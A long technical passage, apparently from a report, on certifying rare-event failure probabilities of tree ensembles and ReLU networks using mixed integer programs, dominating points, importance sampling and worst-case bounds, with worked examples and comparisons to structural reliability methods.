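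Sort the thresholds that the trees use for input $i$ as $c_{i,1} < c_{i,2} < \dots$. The binary variable $z_{i,j}$ is 1 if $x_i \le c_{i,j}$. The variable $y_{t,\ell}$ is 1 if the input reaches leaf $\ell$ of tree $t$, where the output is $v_{t,\ell}$. At a split $s$ that compares $x_i$ with $c_{i,j}$, the left branch leads to the leaves for "yes" and the right branch to the leaves for "no". The constraints are

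$$\sum_t\sum_\ell \lambda_t v_{t,\ell}\,y_{t,\ell} \ge \gamma, \qquad \sum_{\ell} y_{t,\ell} = 1, \qquad z_{i,j} \le z_{i,j+1},$$

$$\sum_{\ell \in \mathrm{left}(s)} y_{t,\ell} \le z_{i,j}, \qquad \sum_{\ell \in \mathrm{right}(s)} y_{t,\ell} \le 1 - z_{i,j}.$$

The second line closes the left branch when the answer is "no" and the right branch when it is "yes". Once the $z$ variables are whole numbers, only one leaf per tree remains open, so the $y$ variables do not need to be declared binary. There is therefore one binary variable per distinct threshold, however many leaves the trees have.

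The 2020 paper of Bai and colleagues has a misprint in the second line, where both constraints refer to the right branch. The first should refer to the left branch, as it does in Mišić's original and the 2018 paper of Huang and colleagues. Copying the misprint gives a wrong certificate. Every right-hand leaf would have to satisfy $y \le z$ and $y \le 1 - z$, so no input could go right, and each tree would always output the value of its leftmost leaf. If those values add up to less than $\gamma$, the solver reports an empty failure region the first time it runs.

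Mišić did not need the exact value of $x$, because a forest's prediction depends only on which thresholds $x$ exceeds. The search for dominating points minimises a distance, so it also needs constraints that connect $x$ to the $z$ variables. If every input lies between $-M$ and $M$, these are

$$x_i \le c_{i,j} + 2M(1 - z_{i,j}), \qquad x_i > c_{i,j} - 2M z_{i,j}.$$

*Tree ensemble kernels for Bayesian optimization with known constraints over mixed-feature spaces* (2022) also adds constraints that link continuous inputs to the splits and names two open-source packages that implement such formulations, ENTMOOT and OMLT.

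For larger forests, Huang and colleagues instead fix a distance, find the largest prediction within it, and repeat with an adjusted distance until the largest prediction just reaches $\gamma$. Each step is close to Mišić's original problem, so they can use his decomposition, which handles the trees one at a time.

### Tests on small predictors

Bai and colleagues ran several two-dimensional tests with 50,000 runs each, including the comparison of a shifted Gaussian with a uniform proposal on a forest of three trees. They also tested a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. They trained both predictors on values of a known function over the square $[0,5]^2$ and again drew inputs from $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ with shrinking $\sigma^2$.

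With one dominating point, the relative error of a single run rose as follows between the least and the most rare setting.

| Predictor | Dominating point | Gaussian at that point | Uniform proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | $(3.05, 2.65)$ | 2.5 to 5 | 5 to 40 |
| Network | $(3.37, 2.61)$ | 2.5 to 10 | 5 to 55 |

At the rarest setting, estimating the network's failure probability to within 10% takes about 10,000 runs with the Gaussian proposal and 300,000 with the uniform one.

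A second function had two peaks, and the search returned two points for each predictor, $(0.11, 4.16)$ and $(4.19, 3.59)$ for the network. The uniform proposal's relative error was about twice the mixture's at first and five to six times at the rarest setting. Both proposals gave similar estimates, but this is weak evidence that the search found the second point correctly, because an input there is about 700 times less likely than one at the first point at $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the ratio grows as $\sigma^2$ shrinks.

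The uniform proposal is a weak baseline. Its largest weight on a failure is the area of the square, 25, times the input density at the nearest failure. That is about $4/\sigma^2$ times the largest weight of the single Gaussian, so the gap between the two must widen as $\sigma^2$ shrinks. In ten dimensions with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, a cube with the same side would make the ratio about $10^8$. Bai and colleagues also simplify the problem by setting $g$ to 0 outside the square, although with a mean of zero at least three quarters of all inputs fall there.

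Bai and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the MAGIC data set, which has 19,020 images from a ground-based telescope, each summarised by ten numbers. The task is to distinguish particle showers caused by gamma rays from those caused by cosmic rays. A forest of ten trees classified 85.6% of the test images correctly, and a network with two hidden layers of 20 units classified 87% correctly. They took a test image that both predictors classified correctly, added Gaussian noise with $\sigma^2$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and estimated the probability that the prediction changed.

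The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network. The list does not depend on $\sigma^2$, because changing the noise level rescales all distances equally and moves none of the half-spaces, so one search was enough for the whole range of noise levels. For the network it took at least 218 solves, including the one that found no new point. The first hidden layer alone can divide a ten-dimensional space into as many as 616,666 regions, so 217 is small by comparison. With equal shares, however, $B$ is 217 times $e^{-\beta^2/2}$.

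Bai and colleagues infer from the narrow confidence intervals after 50,000 runs that their estimates are very accurate. But intervals can also be narrow when a proposal misses most of the failures, so the evidence for accuracy is the solver's final report that no failures were left to cover. Bai and colleagues do not give solving times.

### What the proof of emptiness depends on

A solver works in finite precision and treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below some tolerance. Only some of the resulting errors invalidate the certificate.

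Take the strict inequality in the cuts. Solvers cannot handle "less than" exactly, and the problem may have no nearest point at all. Suppose the network above had no bias of $-1$ and failed at $x_1^+ + x_2^+ \ge 4$, where $x^+$ means $\max(x,0)$. The first point is $(2,2)$, with the cut $x_1 + x_2 < 4$. The nearest remaining failures approach $(4,0)$, which lies on the cut itself and is excluded. If the tester writes $\le$ instead, the solver returns $(2,2)$ again, and the search never ends. Huang and colleagues met the same problem because their points were slightly inexact. Their solution was to require

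$$a_i\cdot(x - a_i) < -\tau$$

with a small positive $\tau$. They used $\tau = 0.1$ with a tolerance of 0.01 in the search for each distance.

This leaves a thin strip in front of each tangent plane where failures may lie outside every half-space. Like any small error in the covering condition, this raises the weight bound only slightly, here by a factor of $e^{\tau}$, or 11% for $\tau = 0.1$. Replacing the strict inequality for forests, $x_i > c_{i,j} - 2Mz_{i,j}$, with $\ge$ lets an input exactly on a threshold count as being on either side, which can only add failures to the problem.

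Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues discuss tolerances in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on an annual contest between programs that prove properties of networks. A tolerance enlarges the set of allowed inputs, so a property that holds exactly can appear to fail. In the search, this error produces a false failure and perhaps an unnecessary dominating point. The dangerous error is a false report of emptiness, which can arise from rounding in the bounds $l$ and $u$ or inside the solver and is much harder to detect. When programs in the contest disagree, the organisers ask for the input that violates the property and check it, so a program that wrongly claims a proof is caught only if another program finds such an input.

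Solvers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network runs in floating point. Ladner and colleagues note that inputs very close to the boundary may change from safe to failing with the software version, the hardware or the order of additions. They fixed one software version as the reference for the contest, but concede that the answer still depends on the implementation. A tester can avoid this problem by searching with a slightly lower threshold $\gamma - \eta$, where $\eta$ is a proved limit on the rounding error in the output, so that the half-spaces cover every input on which the real network could fail. The simulated runs still use the real network and the original threshold.

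Limiting each input to $[-M,M]$ is another assumption, because Gaussian inputs are unbounded. The probability that any of $d$ standard normal inputs falls outside this range is at most $2d\,P(N(0,1) \ge M)$, which is $1.2 \times 10^{-14}$ for ten inputs and $M = 8$. The tester can count inputs outside the range as safe during the simulation and add $2d\,P(N(0,1) \ge M)$ to the upper bound at the end.

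During the simulation, a tester can check whether each failing input lies in one of the half-spaces, up to the slack $\tau$. Any exception disproves the covering condition, but a run without exceptions does not prove it, because the proposal may never sample the failures that the search missed.

### How large can the predictor be?

Mišić proved that finding the best input is NP-hard for tree ensembles, and mixed integer programs for ReLU networks are also NP-hard in general. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that if an exact method branches on the two states of each unstable unit, the number of subproblems can grow as $2^U$, where $U$ is the number of unstable units. Each unit shown to be stable therefore halves the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact method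 runs in polynomial expected time on every network after a little random noise is added to the weights, even with one hidden layer. This is a worst-case result and does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

In practice, the total number of units is a poor guide to solving time. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLU units, trained in different ways. The one with an average of 121 unstable units per image took 3.5 seconds, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. They also handled a network of 107,496 units, reaching their time limit on only 0.31% of the images. But that network's training had made it easy to verify, and its inputs could vary only slightly around each image.

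Exact methods reach their limits much earlier on networks with ordinary training. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) tests a network that classifies handwritten digits and has five layers of 100 units. Each pixel could change by at most 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks succeeded on 10% of the images, so at most 90% could be robust. A full mixed integer program with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image proved robustness for 40%. The leading verification program, α,β-CROWN, proved 33% with a limit of 10 seconds per image, but only 40% with 2,000 seconds.

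Finding dominating points is harder than solving these benchmarks. The search box must contain almost all of the input probability. If it extends eight standard deviations on each side of the mean, it matches a pixel range of 0.026 on each side only when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.003. In a wider box, more units are unstable. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds over the full input range instead of the neighbourhood of one image, the average solving time rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds. The cuts do not help much, because they remove only distant half-spaces and leave all the inputs around the mean. A benchmark query also ends as soon as the program finds one failure, whereas in this search each failure adds a cut and starts another solve.

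The search is therefore more likely to handle the MAGIC network, which has 40 units and ten inputs, than an image classifier with thousands of units. It may also handle networks with a few hundred units when most of the units are stable.

The final solve only has to show that $g(x) < \gamma$ on the remainder. Unlike the other solves, it doesn't need a nearest point, so any sound verification program will do, including one that replaces the network with a simpler upper bound on its output. Liao and colleagues give binary variables to only a few important units and relax the rest. After a short run of α,β-CROWN, this method left 8–15% of images undecided on networks where α,β-CROWN alone had left 20–58%, including one network with 16,634 ReLU units. The winner of the 2026 contest, again α,β-CROWN, uses mixed integer programs only for smaller networks. For the others, it computes linear bounds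 on graphics processors and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. A tester could use such a program to prove that the remainder contains no failures, and find the dominating points with faster, inexact searches.

For forests, Mišić solved small and medium-sized problems to optimality within minutes, and his large-scale methods reached optimal or nearly optimal solutions for drug-design forests with thousands of inputs within two hours. Those problems maximised a prediction, without the quadratic distance or the cuts used in the search for dominating points. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) shows that the relaxation of his formulation is not as tight as possible even for a single tree, so faster solves may be possible.

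A tester who is given a fixed predictor has to accept its size, but one who trains $g$ to imitate a crash simulator, as Arief and colleagues do, can choose a network small enough for the search to finish.

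## Does every dominating point have to be found?

The search for dominating points can take too long to finish. In their 2021 paper, Bai and colleagues ran it on a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels and two layers of 20 ReLU units. It took a week to find 100 points, and they stopped there without knowing how many were left. A partial list may be worthless by the variance-based criteria, because one missing point can make the relative second moment grow exponentially. Bai and colleagues call these criteria over-conservative, arguing that a tester who does a moderate number of runs will almost never see the rare, enormous importance weights that inflate the variance.

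### Probabilistic efficiency

Their alternative measures the error directly instead of the variance. For a given number of runs and a given $\delta$, the measure is the smallest fraction $\varepsilon$ such that the estimate misses $\mu$ by more than $\varepsilon\mu$ with probability at most $\delta$. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if this fraction tends to zero for every $\delta$ as the failure becomes rarer, while the number of runs grows more slowly than any power of $1/\mu$. The weak version only requires the fraction to stay below 1 in the limit, so that the estimate has roughly the right magnitude. By Chebyshev's inequality, every asymptotically optimal estimator is also strongly probabilistically efficient.

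To see when a partial list is enough, split the failure region into a part that the proposal handles well, with probability $\mu_1$, and a neglected part with probability $\mu_2$. Let $q_2$ be the chance that one draw from the proposal lands in the neglected part, and let $Z_1$ be the weighted output with only the first part counted as failure. Bai and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z_1)}{n\mu_1^2\,(\delta - nq_2)}} + \frac{\mu_2}{\mu}.$$

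The proof follows the same steps as that of the under-estimation theorem, with $nq_2$ bounding the probability that a batch hits the neglected part. The right-hand side is small if the proposal is efficient for $\mu_1$, the batch is unlikely to hit the neglected part, and that part contributes little to the failure probability.

For light-tailed inputs and a finite dominating set, all of this holds in the limit even if the tester moves the proposal's mean only to the nearest failure. If several failures tie for nearest, the proposal must include all of them in its mixture. Using only one of the tied points gives the weak version, provided that its half-space still contains a fixed share of $\mu$.

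The theorem sets both a minimum and a maximum number of runs. More runs always help when the set of dominating points is complete, but with a partial list, a tester who keeps sampling will eventually draw a failure that the list doesn't cover, and that failure will have a huge weight.

### Experiments with partial lists

Bai and colleagues tested the one-point proposal on three problems where it is provably not asymptotically optimal. One is a counterexample that Glasserman and Wang had used against such proposals, in which failure means that a sum of $m$ random terms is too high or too low. With 10,000 runs, the one-sided proposal gave almost the same estimates as a method that treats both sides. The neglected side held 0.8% of the failure probability at $m = 10$ and about two parts in a million at $m = 30$.

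Their second problem is a random walk of ten normal steps that fails if the running sum ever reaches a given level. It has ten dominating points, one for each step. In the rarest setting of their main comparison, the true failure probability was about $9.51 \times 10^{-8}$. The estimate was $9.15 \times 10^{-8}$ with only the nearest point and $9.23 \times 10^{-8}$ with all ten, but the confidence interval was about twice as wide with all ten.

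The half-space of the nearest point held only 85% of the failure probability here, but the one-point estimate was less than 15% too low. About 0.4% of the draws failed outside that half-space, and their weights supplied most of the missing probability. The proposal reached these other failures because they lie close enough to the first tangent plane. In the two-tail example, the neglected failures were on the opposite side of the mean, and the estimate was six times too low.

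The third problem was the digit classifier, with Gaussian noise on every pixel. Bai and colleagues compared proposals that used from 1 to 41 dominating points, with 100,000 runs each, and the estimates hardly differed. Plain sampling with $10^7$ runs gave consistent values in the less rare settings but no usable estimates in the rarer ones. The nearest point's half-space contained 78–81% of the failure probability, and the second added 11–13%.

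The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. At the three higher noise levels, the 95% normal interval contained the true value in only 87–89% of repetitions with one dominating point, and in 93–95% with 100. An interval based on the empirical Bernstein inequality, with the maximum weight computed from the one point, contained the true value at least 97.7% of the time. Its theoretical guarantee is only asymptotic, because neglected failures can have weights above that maximum. At the lowest noise level, the normal interval contained the true value in 94.9% of repetitions. This is weak evidence that the intervals improve as failures become rarer, because the reference value, from $10^{10}$ plain runs, was uncertain by about 5%.

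### What the limit theorem leaves out

Bai and colleagues give their own example of under-estimation. A predictor fails above 4 or below $-4.04$, in units of standard deviations, and the tester samples from $N(4,1)$. A draw lands in the left tail with probability $4.4 \times 10^{-16}$, so a batch of 1,000 runs will almost never include one. The left tail holds 46% of the failure probability, so the estimate is 46% too low. In the inequality above, 10,000 runs with $\delta = 5\%$ reduce the square-root term to about 0.1, but $\mu_2/\mu$ stays at 0.46 regardless of the number of runs.

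They consider an error of this size arguably acceptable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. But the error is this small only because there are two tails. If 50 groups of failures lay at nearly the same distance in different directions, a proposal centred on one of them would give an estimate about a fiftieth of the true value.

All four authors also co-wrote the paper by Arief and colleagues, which proves a theorem about the opposite danger, under-estimation. The two results are compatible because probabilistic efficiency assumes that the tester has found the nearest failure. An exact solver finds it in its first solve, while a black-box search may stop at a more distant one and miss most of the failure probability. Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the variance-based ones, which they call safer whenever finding all the points is feasible.

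Bai and colleagues also propose a stopping rule for Gaussian inputs and piecewise linear predictors. The tester fixes a constant $C > 1$ and stops when the squared distance of the next point is more than $C$ times that of the previous one. Any such $C$ gives strong probabilistic efficiency. But with failures at 4 and $-4.04$, $C = 1.01$ stops after one point, while $C = 1.1$ keeps both. They acknowledge that $C$ affects the accuracy at any fixed threshold, and that a tester with a single problem can usually pick a $C$ that stops the search at one point.

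A tester can safely drop a point if its half-space adds little failure probability beyond what the other half-spaces already cover. Distance is only a rough guide to how much a point adds. For the digit classifier, the fourth-nearest point added about 1% of $\mu$ and the third-nearest about 0.3%. Dropping a known point at distance $\beta_i$ omits at most the probability of its half-space, $P(N(0,1) \ge \beta_i)$. The tester can't calculate this bound for points the search missed, because their distances are unknown.

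### A bound for a search stopped early

The search finds points in order of distance, which limits how much failure probability can remain uncovered. Suppose it stops after $k$ points, and let $\beta$ be a distance within which the solver has proved that no uncovered failure exists. If the solves were exact, $\beta$ can be the distance of the last point found. Interrupting the next solve may give a larger value, because mixed integer solvers keep a proven lower bound on the distance while they run.

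All remaining failures are then at least $\beta$ from the mean, so their total probability is at most that of a $d$-dimensional standard normal input landing outside a ball of radius $\beta$. For even $d$ this is

$$P(\|X\| \ge \beta) = e^{-\beta^2/2}\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1}\frac{(\beta^2/2)^j}{j!}.$$

Let $U$ be an upper bound on the failure probability inside the $k$ half-spaces, from any inequality that uses a maximum weight. With the same confidence as $U$,

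$$\mu \le U + P(\|X\| \ge \beta).$$

The tester must count a failing input as safe during the simulation if it lies in none of the $k$ half-spaces, because its weight could exceed the maximum $B$ that $U$ relies on. The added term already accounts for the probability of such inputs.

The added term depends heavily on the number of inputs.

| Inputs $d$ | Probability outside radius 6 | Radius that leaves $10^{-9}$ outside |
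|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | 6.1 |
| 2 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 6.4 |
| 10 | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 7.9 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 9.1 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 10.9 |
| 784 | almost 1 | 32.3 |

With one input, a search out to six standard deviations covers nearly all of the input distribution. With ten, the probability outside the searched region is larger than many failure probabilities that a tester would want to certify. A noisy image with 784 pixels is typically about 28 standard deviations from the original, so the same search covers almost none of the distribution.

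The bound is loose because it treats every input outside the ball as a failure. For example, the two-unit network that fails when $\max(x_1-1,0) + \max(x_2-1,0) \ge 3$ has failure probability $\mu = 2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. After two solves, the search has found $(2.5,2.5)$ and, say, $(4,0)$. The failures still uncovered, near $(0,4)$, have probability $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, but the bound from the ball of radius 4 is $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$, which is more than $\mu$. Two more solves would remove the term.

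For a piecewise linear predictor, counting the pieces can give a better bound. The uncovered failures form at most $N$ convex sets, where $N$ is the number of convex pieces of the failure region, because the cuts leave each piece convex. Each set lies in a half-space at distance at least $\beta$, so

$$\mu_{\text{rest}} \le N\,P(N(0,1) \ge \beta).$$

The two-unit network has at most four pieces, so a search out to $\beta = 4$ misses a failure probability of at most $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$. The digit classifier has 40 units and nine wrong answers, so it has at most $9 \times 2^{40} \approx 10^{13}$ pieces. Searching out to 9.7 standard deviations would reduce the bound to $10^{-9}$, whereas the ball would need a radius of 32.3. That is still more than twice the distance to the classifier's nearest failure at the highest noise level, which is at most 4.3 standard deviations from the image. The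 ball is the better choice for the ten-input telescope network of 40 units, because it needs a radius of 7.9 while counting pieces needs about 9.4.

### The excluded ball in structural reliability

Structural engineers have excluded such a ball from sampling when estimating failure probabilities since at least 1986 (Harbitz, *An efficient sampling method for probability of failure calculation*). They transform the random loads and material properties to independent standard normal variables, find the distance from the origin to the nearest failure, and sample only inputs beyond that distance.

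Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, states the bound itself for models that return only "failure" or "success". If no failure lies within radius $r$, the failure probability is at most the probability outside that radius, because in the worst case everything outside fails. He uses the bound to decide how far out to sample, and ignores the region beyond a second radius, which contains only a ten-thousandth of the outside probability.

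He sets the radius from model runs at selected points, without proving that the ball contains no failures. For ten variables, his rule places 161 points on the sphere that leaves a probability of $10^{-6}$ outside. He warns that too few points can miss a narrow failure region. The bound relies on the evidence that the ball contains no failures, and a solver can prove this for a small ReLU network or forest.

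*An Adaptive Directional Importance Sampling method for structural reliability* (Grooteman, 2011) estimates the failure probability by drawing random directions, finding the distance at which the structure fails along each one, and averaging the probabilities that a normal input lands beyond those distances. It uses the actual distances instead of assuming the worst case, failure at distance $\beta$ in all directions. Grooteman runs the full structural model where the failure boundary lies inside a sphere with a radius slightly larger than the nearest-failure distance. Elsewhere he uses a fast approximation fitted to earlier runs, reasoning that those directions contribute little to the failure probability. This saves many model runs, but he does not bound the approximation error, so the result is an estimate and cannot replace the term $P(\|X\| \ge \beta)$ in a certificate. He recommends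 the method for up to about 40 variables.

### The cost of extra mixture components

Including every point in the mixture can increase the number of runs needed. With equal shares, the maximum weight is $B = r\,e^{-\beta^2/2}$, where $\beta$ is now the distance of the nearest failure. The number of runs that Maurer's inequality requires grows in proportion to $B/\mu$, and so to the number of points $r$. If a search has found 10 points at distance 4 and 200 more at distance 6, equal shares for all 210 give $B = 0.070$, while a mixture of the nearest 10 gives $B = 0.0034$ and needs about a twentieth of the runs. Dropping the other 200 adds at most $200 \times 9.9 \times 10^{-10} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ to the upper bound. This is less than 1% of $\mu$ if at least one of the near half-spaces consists entirely of failures.

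The random walk shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Bai and colleagues gave all ten points equal shares. The resulting interval was twice as wide, so the ten-point proposal needs more than four times as many runs for the same accuracy. Much of this increase comes from the equal shares. In the example with 210 points, shares proportional to $e^{-\beta_i^2/2}$ keep $B$ at 0.0034 without dropping any points, because the 200 distant points together receive only about one draw in a thousand.

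Shares do not reduce the computation needed for the weights, since each weight requires the density of every component. For the digit classifier with 100 points, this takes about 78,000 multiplications per run, compared with about 16,000 for the network itself. Bai and colleagues repeated their coverage test 100,000 times with one point, but only 1,000 times with 100 points because the large mixture was slow. The extra arithmetic hardly matters if each run is a slow driving simulation.

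## What must a proposal already know about the failure region?

Every certificate so far that improved on plain sampling used a proved fact about where the failures can lie, such as a half-space that contains them all or a ball that contains none. Huang, Lam and Zhao observe in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information* that the design and efficiency of importance sampling often rely on such knowledge. Arief and colleagues add that general-purpose methods such as cross-entropy don't need it, but give up a full guarantee. A better algorithm cannot remove this trade-off, because if any set of inputs might be the failure region, no proposal supports a smaller upper bound than plain sampling after a batch without failures.

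### Two systems with the same record

The argument makes three assumptions. The inputs have a continuous distribution, so the tester cannot try every input. Any set of inputs may be the failure region. The tester learns about the system only by running it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from a proposal $q$.

Let $a = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$, which is slightly less than $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. Rank all inputs by their weight $p(x)/q(x)$, largest first, and collect them from the top into a set $A$ until $q(A)$ is just below $a$. The mean weight of a draw from $q$ is 1, so the mean weight of the draws that land in $A$ is at least 1. That mean equals $p(A)/q(A)$, and therefore $p(A) \ge q(A)$. (If $q$ is zero on inputs that $p$ can produce, those inputs go into $A$ first, and the inequality still holds.)

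Now compare a system that never fails with one that fails exactly on $A$. All $n$ draws miss $A$ with probability

$$(1 - q(A))^n > (1-a)^n = \delta,$$

and the two systems then produce identical records. Suppose the tester's rule is to report an upper bound below $p(A)$ whenever no run fails. On the second system this report is false, and the tester makes it with probability above $\delta$, so the rule is invalid. Since $q(A)$ can be as close to $a$ as we like, a valid rule must report at least

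$$1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

after a batch without failures. For 10,000 runs and $\delta = 5\%$ this is $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$.

Plain sampling reaches this value exactly, and other proposals can do far worse. If the input is standard normal and the tester draws from $N(4,1)$, the weights decrease with $x$, so $A$ is the set $x \le 0.57$. Its probability under $p$ is 0.715. After 10,000 runs without a failure, a tester who has not ruled out any possible failure region must report an upper bound of at least 71.5% on the failure probability.

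A rule might instead report different values for different failure-free batches, depending on where the draws fell or on a coin toss. Suppose that on the system that never fails, such a rule reports less than some value $b$ in a fraction $f$ of batches. Now suppose the system instead fails on a region of probability $b$, scattered at random over many tiny pieces of the input space. Wherever the $n$ draws fall, they all miss this region with probability about $(1-b)^n$, and the report is then the same as before. The rule therefore reports less than the true failure probability in at least about $f(1-b)^n$ of batches, so validity requires $f(1-b)^n \le \delta$. With 10,000 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, the tester can report less than $10^{-4}$ in at most 14% of batches and less than $10^{-5}$ in at most 5.5%. The second figure is barely above the 5% a tester could reach with no runs at all, by reporting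 zero at random one time in 20.

Adapting the proposal during the simulation does not help much either. Until the first failure, an adaptive method gets the same results from both systems. The probability that any of its runs hits a given region is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual runs, so the same construction gives a limit of at least $(1-\delta)/n$, or $9.5 \times 10^{-5}$. Numerical outputs do not help without further assumptions, since $g$ may jump above the threshold on $A$ and be unchanged everywhere else. The certificate of Dietrich and colleagues makes no assumption about the failures, so no sharper inequality could bring it below this limit.

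A solver violates the third premise. It reads the network's weights, so it can prove that a region is safe without running the network there.

Finding one failure is much easier than proving an upper bound on the failure probability. Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, designs proposals for finding a failure. The expected number of draws from a proposal $q$ until one lands in a rare set $S$ is $1/q(S)$, so the tester only needs a proposal that gives $S$ a large probability. For an upper bound, $q(S)$ must not be much smaller than $p(S)$ for any set $S$ that might be the failure region.

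### The worst ratio over the possible regions

Suppose the tester can prove that the failure region belongs to some family of sets. The argument with two systems then applies only to sets in the family. After a batch without failures, the smallest valid report is the largest $p(S)$ among the sets in the family with $q(S) < a$. A simpler bound uses the worst ratio

$$W = \sup_S \frac{p(S)}{q(S)}.$$

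Since $q(S)$ is at least $\mu/W$, the argument for a known maximum weight $B$ carries over, and after a batch without failures the tester can report

$$\mu \le \frac{W\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

$B$ bounds the weight of each failing input, whereas $p(S)/q(S)$ is the average weight of the draws that land in $S$, so $W$ is at most $B$. When the family contains every set, $W$ is the largest weight over all inputs, which is at least 1 for every proposal and equals 1 only for plain sampling.

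The simplest useful family consists of all subsets of a known region $K$. The ratio for $K$ itself is $p(K)/q(K)$, which is at least $p(K)$ because $q(K)$ cannot exceed 1. Drawing from $p$ restricted to $K$ makes the ratio exactly $p(K)$ for every subset, so the smallest possible worst-case ratio is $p(K)$, the probability of the inputs that the tester has not ruled out. After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper bound on $\mu$ is $p(K)\ln(1/\delta)/n$. If the input is standard normal and every failure has $x \ge 4$, then $p(K) = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and 10,000 failure-free runs from the restricted distribution certify $\mu \le 9.5 \times 10^{-9}$ at $\delta = 0.05$.

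### What different facts are worth

The following figures are for ten standard normal inputs and 10,000 runs without a failure, at 95% confidence, with the best proposal for each fact.

| What the tester has proved | Worst ratio $W$ | Upper bound on $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| The failure region is convex | about 1 | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| No failure lies within 6 standard deviations | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
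| Every failure lies beyond a known plane at distance 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Failures are monotone, and the input $(6,\dots,6)$ is safe | $9.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Every failure lies beyond a known plane at distance 6 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-13}$ |

Knowing only that the failure region is convex does not help in choosing a proposal. We can divide the input space into about $1/a$ parallel slabs that each have probability $a$ under $p$. Their probabilities under $q$ add up to at most 1, so at least one slab has probability of about $a$ or less under $q$. Slabs are convex, so any proposal can miss a convex failure region as easily as an irregular one.

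Convexity becomes valuable once the tester also knows the nearest failure, because all other failures then lie beyond the tangent plane at that point. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use this fact directly. Their proposal draws the distance beyond the plane from an exponential distribution and leaves the other directions unchanged. If the plane is at distance $\beta$, no failing input weighs more than

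$$\frac{e^{-\beta^2/2}}{\beta\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

At $\beta = 4$ this largest weight is $3.35 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 6% above the probability of the half-space, the smallest value any proposal can achieve when failures may lie anywhere beyond the plane. The largest weight under the shifted Gaussian $N(4,1)$ is ten times higher.

Suppose failure is monotone, meaning that raising any coordinate of a failing input leaves it failing. Then a safe run at $x$ proves that every input below $x$ in all coordinates is safe. One safe run at $(6,\dots,6)$ rules out failure everywhere except at inputs with some coordinate above 6, which have total probability $9.9 \times 10^{-9}$. If that run fails, the tester has to try smaller inputs, where a safe run rules out less. Monotonicity may be a reasonable assumption when increasing any input makes a driving scenario harder, but there is no reason to expect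 it for the pixels in an image. Arief and colleagues build a black-box method on this assumption.

Smoothness is harder to exploit. Suppose the tester knows that $g$ changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Any closed set $S$ can still be the failure region, because the function

$$g(x) = \gamma - \text{distance from } x \text{ to } S$$

satisfies this limit and reaches $\gamma$ exactly on $S$. Records of safe and failing runs are therefore worth no more than before. The numerical outputs do help, since a run with $g(x) = \gamma - 1$ proves that the ball of radius 1 around $x$ contains no failures in its interior. But with ten inputs, the region outside radius 7.9 still has probability $10^{-9}$, and covering the inside with balls of radius 1 takes nearly a billion runs.

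A proposal can give an estimate with finite variance even if it was chosen without knowing where the failures are. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) ensures finite variance by constraining a mixture proposal. For Gaussian inputs, it is enough that one component has more than half the input's variance in every direction. But finite variance does not guarantee stability with a fixed number of runs, as the paper says and the two-tail example shows.

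### Stretching ordinary draws

A tester who does not know where the failures are may still know how fast the risk grows far from the mean. *Achieving Efficiency in Black-Box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-Structuring Importance Samplers* (Deo and Murthy, 2023) uses this growth rate to build a proposal without searching for dominating points. The method is meant for risk functions defined by linear or integer programs, piecewise quadratic objectives or neural networks, where choosing an explicit proposal analytically soon becomes impractical.

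Let $\gamma$ be the threshold of interest and $l$ a lower one that ordinary draws exceed fairly often. The sampler draws $X$ from the input distribution and runs the predictor on a stretched copy $T(X)$, with coordinates

$$T_i(x) = x_i\left(\frac{\gamma}{l}\right)^{\kappa_i(x)}, \qquad \kappa_i(x) = \frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\log(1+|x_i|)}{\max_j \log(1+|x_j|)}.$$

Far from the mean, doubling the input multiplies the risk by about $2^\rho$, where $\rho$ is the growth exponent. The largest coordinate of a draw grows by the factor $(\gamma/l)^{1/\rho}$ and the smaller ones by less. For example, with $\gamma/l = 4$ and $\rho = 1$, the draw $(1, 0.1)$ becomes $(4, 0.12)$.

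If the risk grows like a power $\rho$ of distance, stretching a draw by $(\gamma/l)^{1/\rho}$ multiplies its risk by $\gamma/l$, so a draw with risk above $l$ tends to end up with risk above $\gamma$. The less rare draws show which combinations of inputs are dangerous, and the stretch extends this pattern outwards. Using unequal exponents across coordinates matters because a rare failure usually involves a few extreme coordinates and many ordinary ones. Widening ten Gaussian coordinates by a factor of 4 each would multiply the weights by $4^{10}$, about a million.

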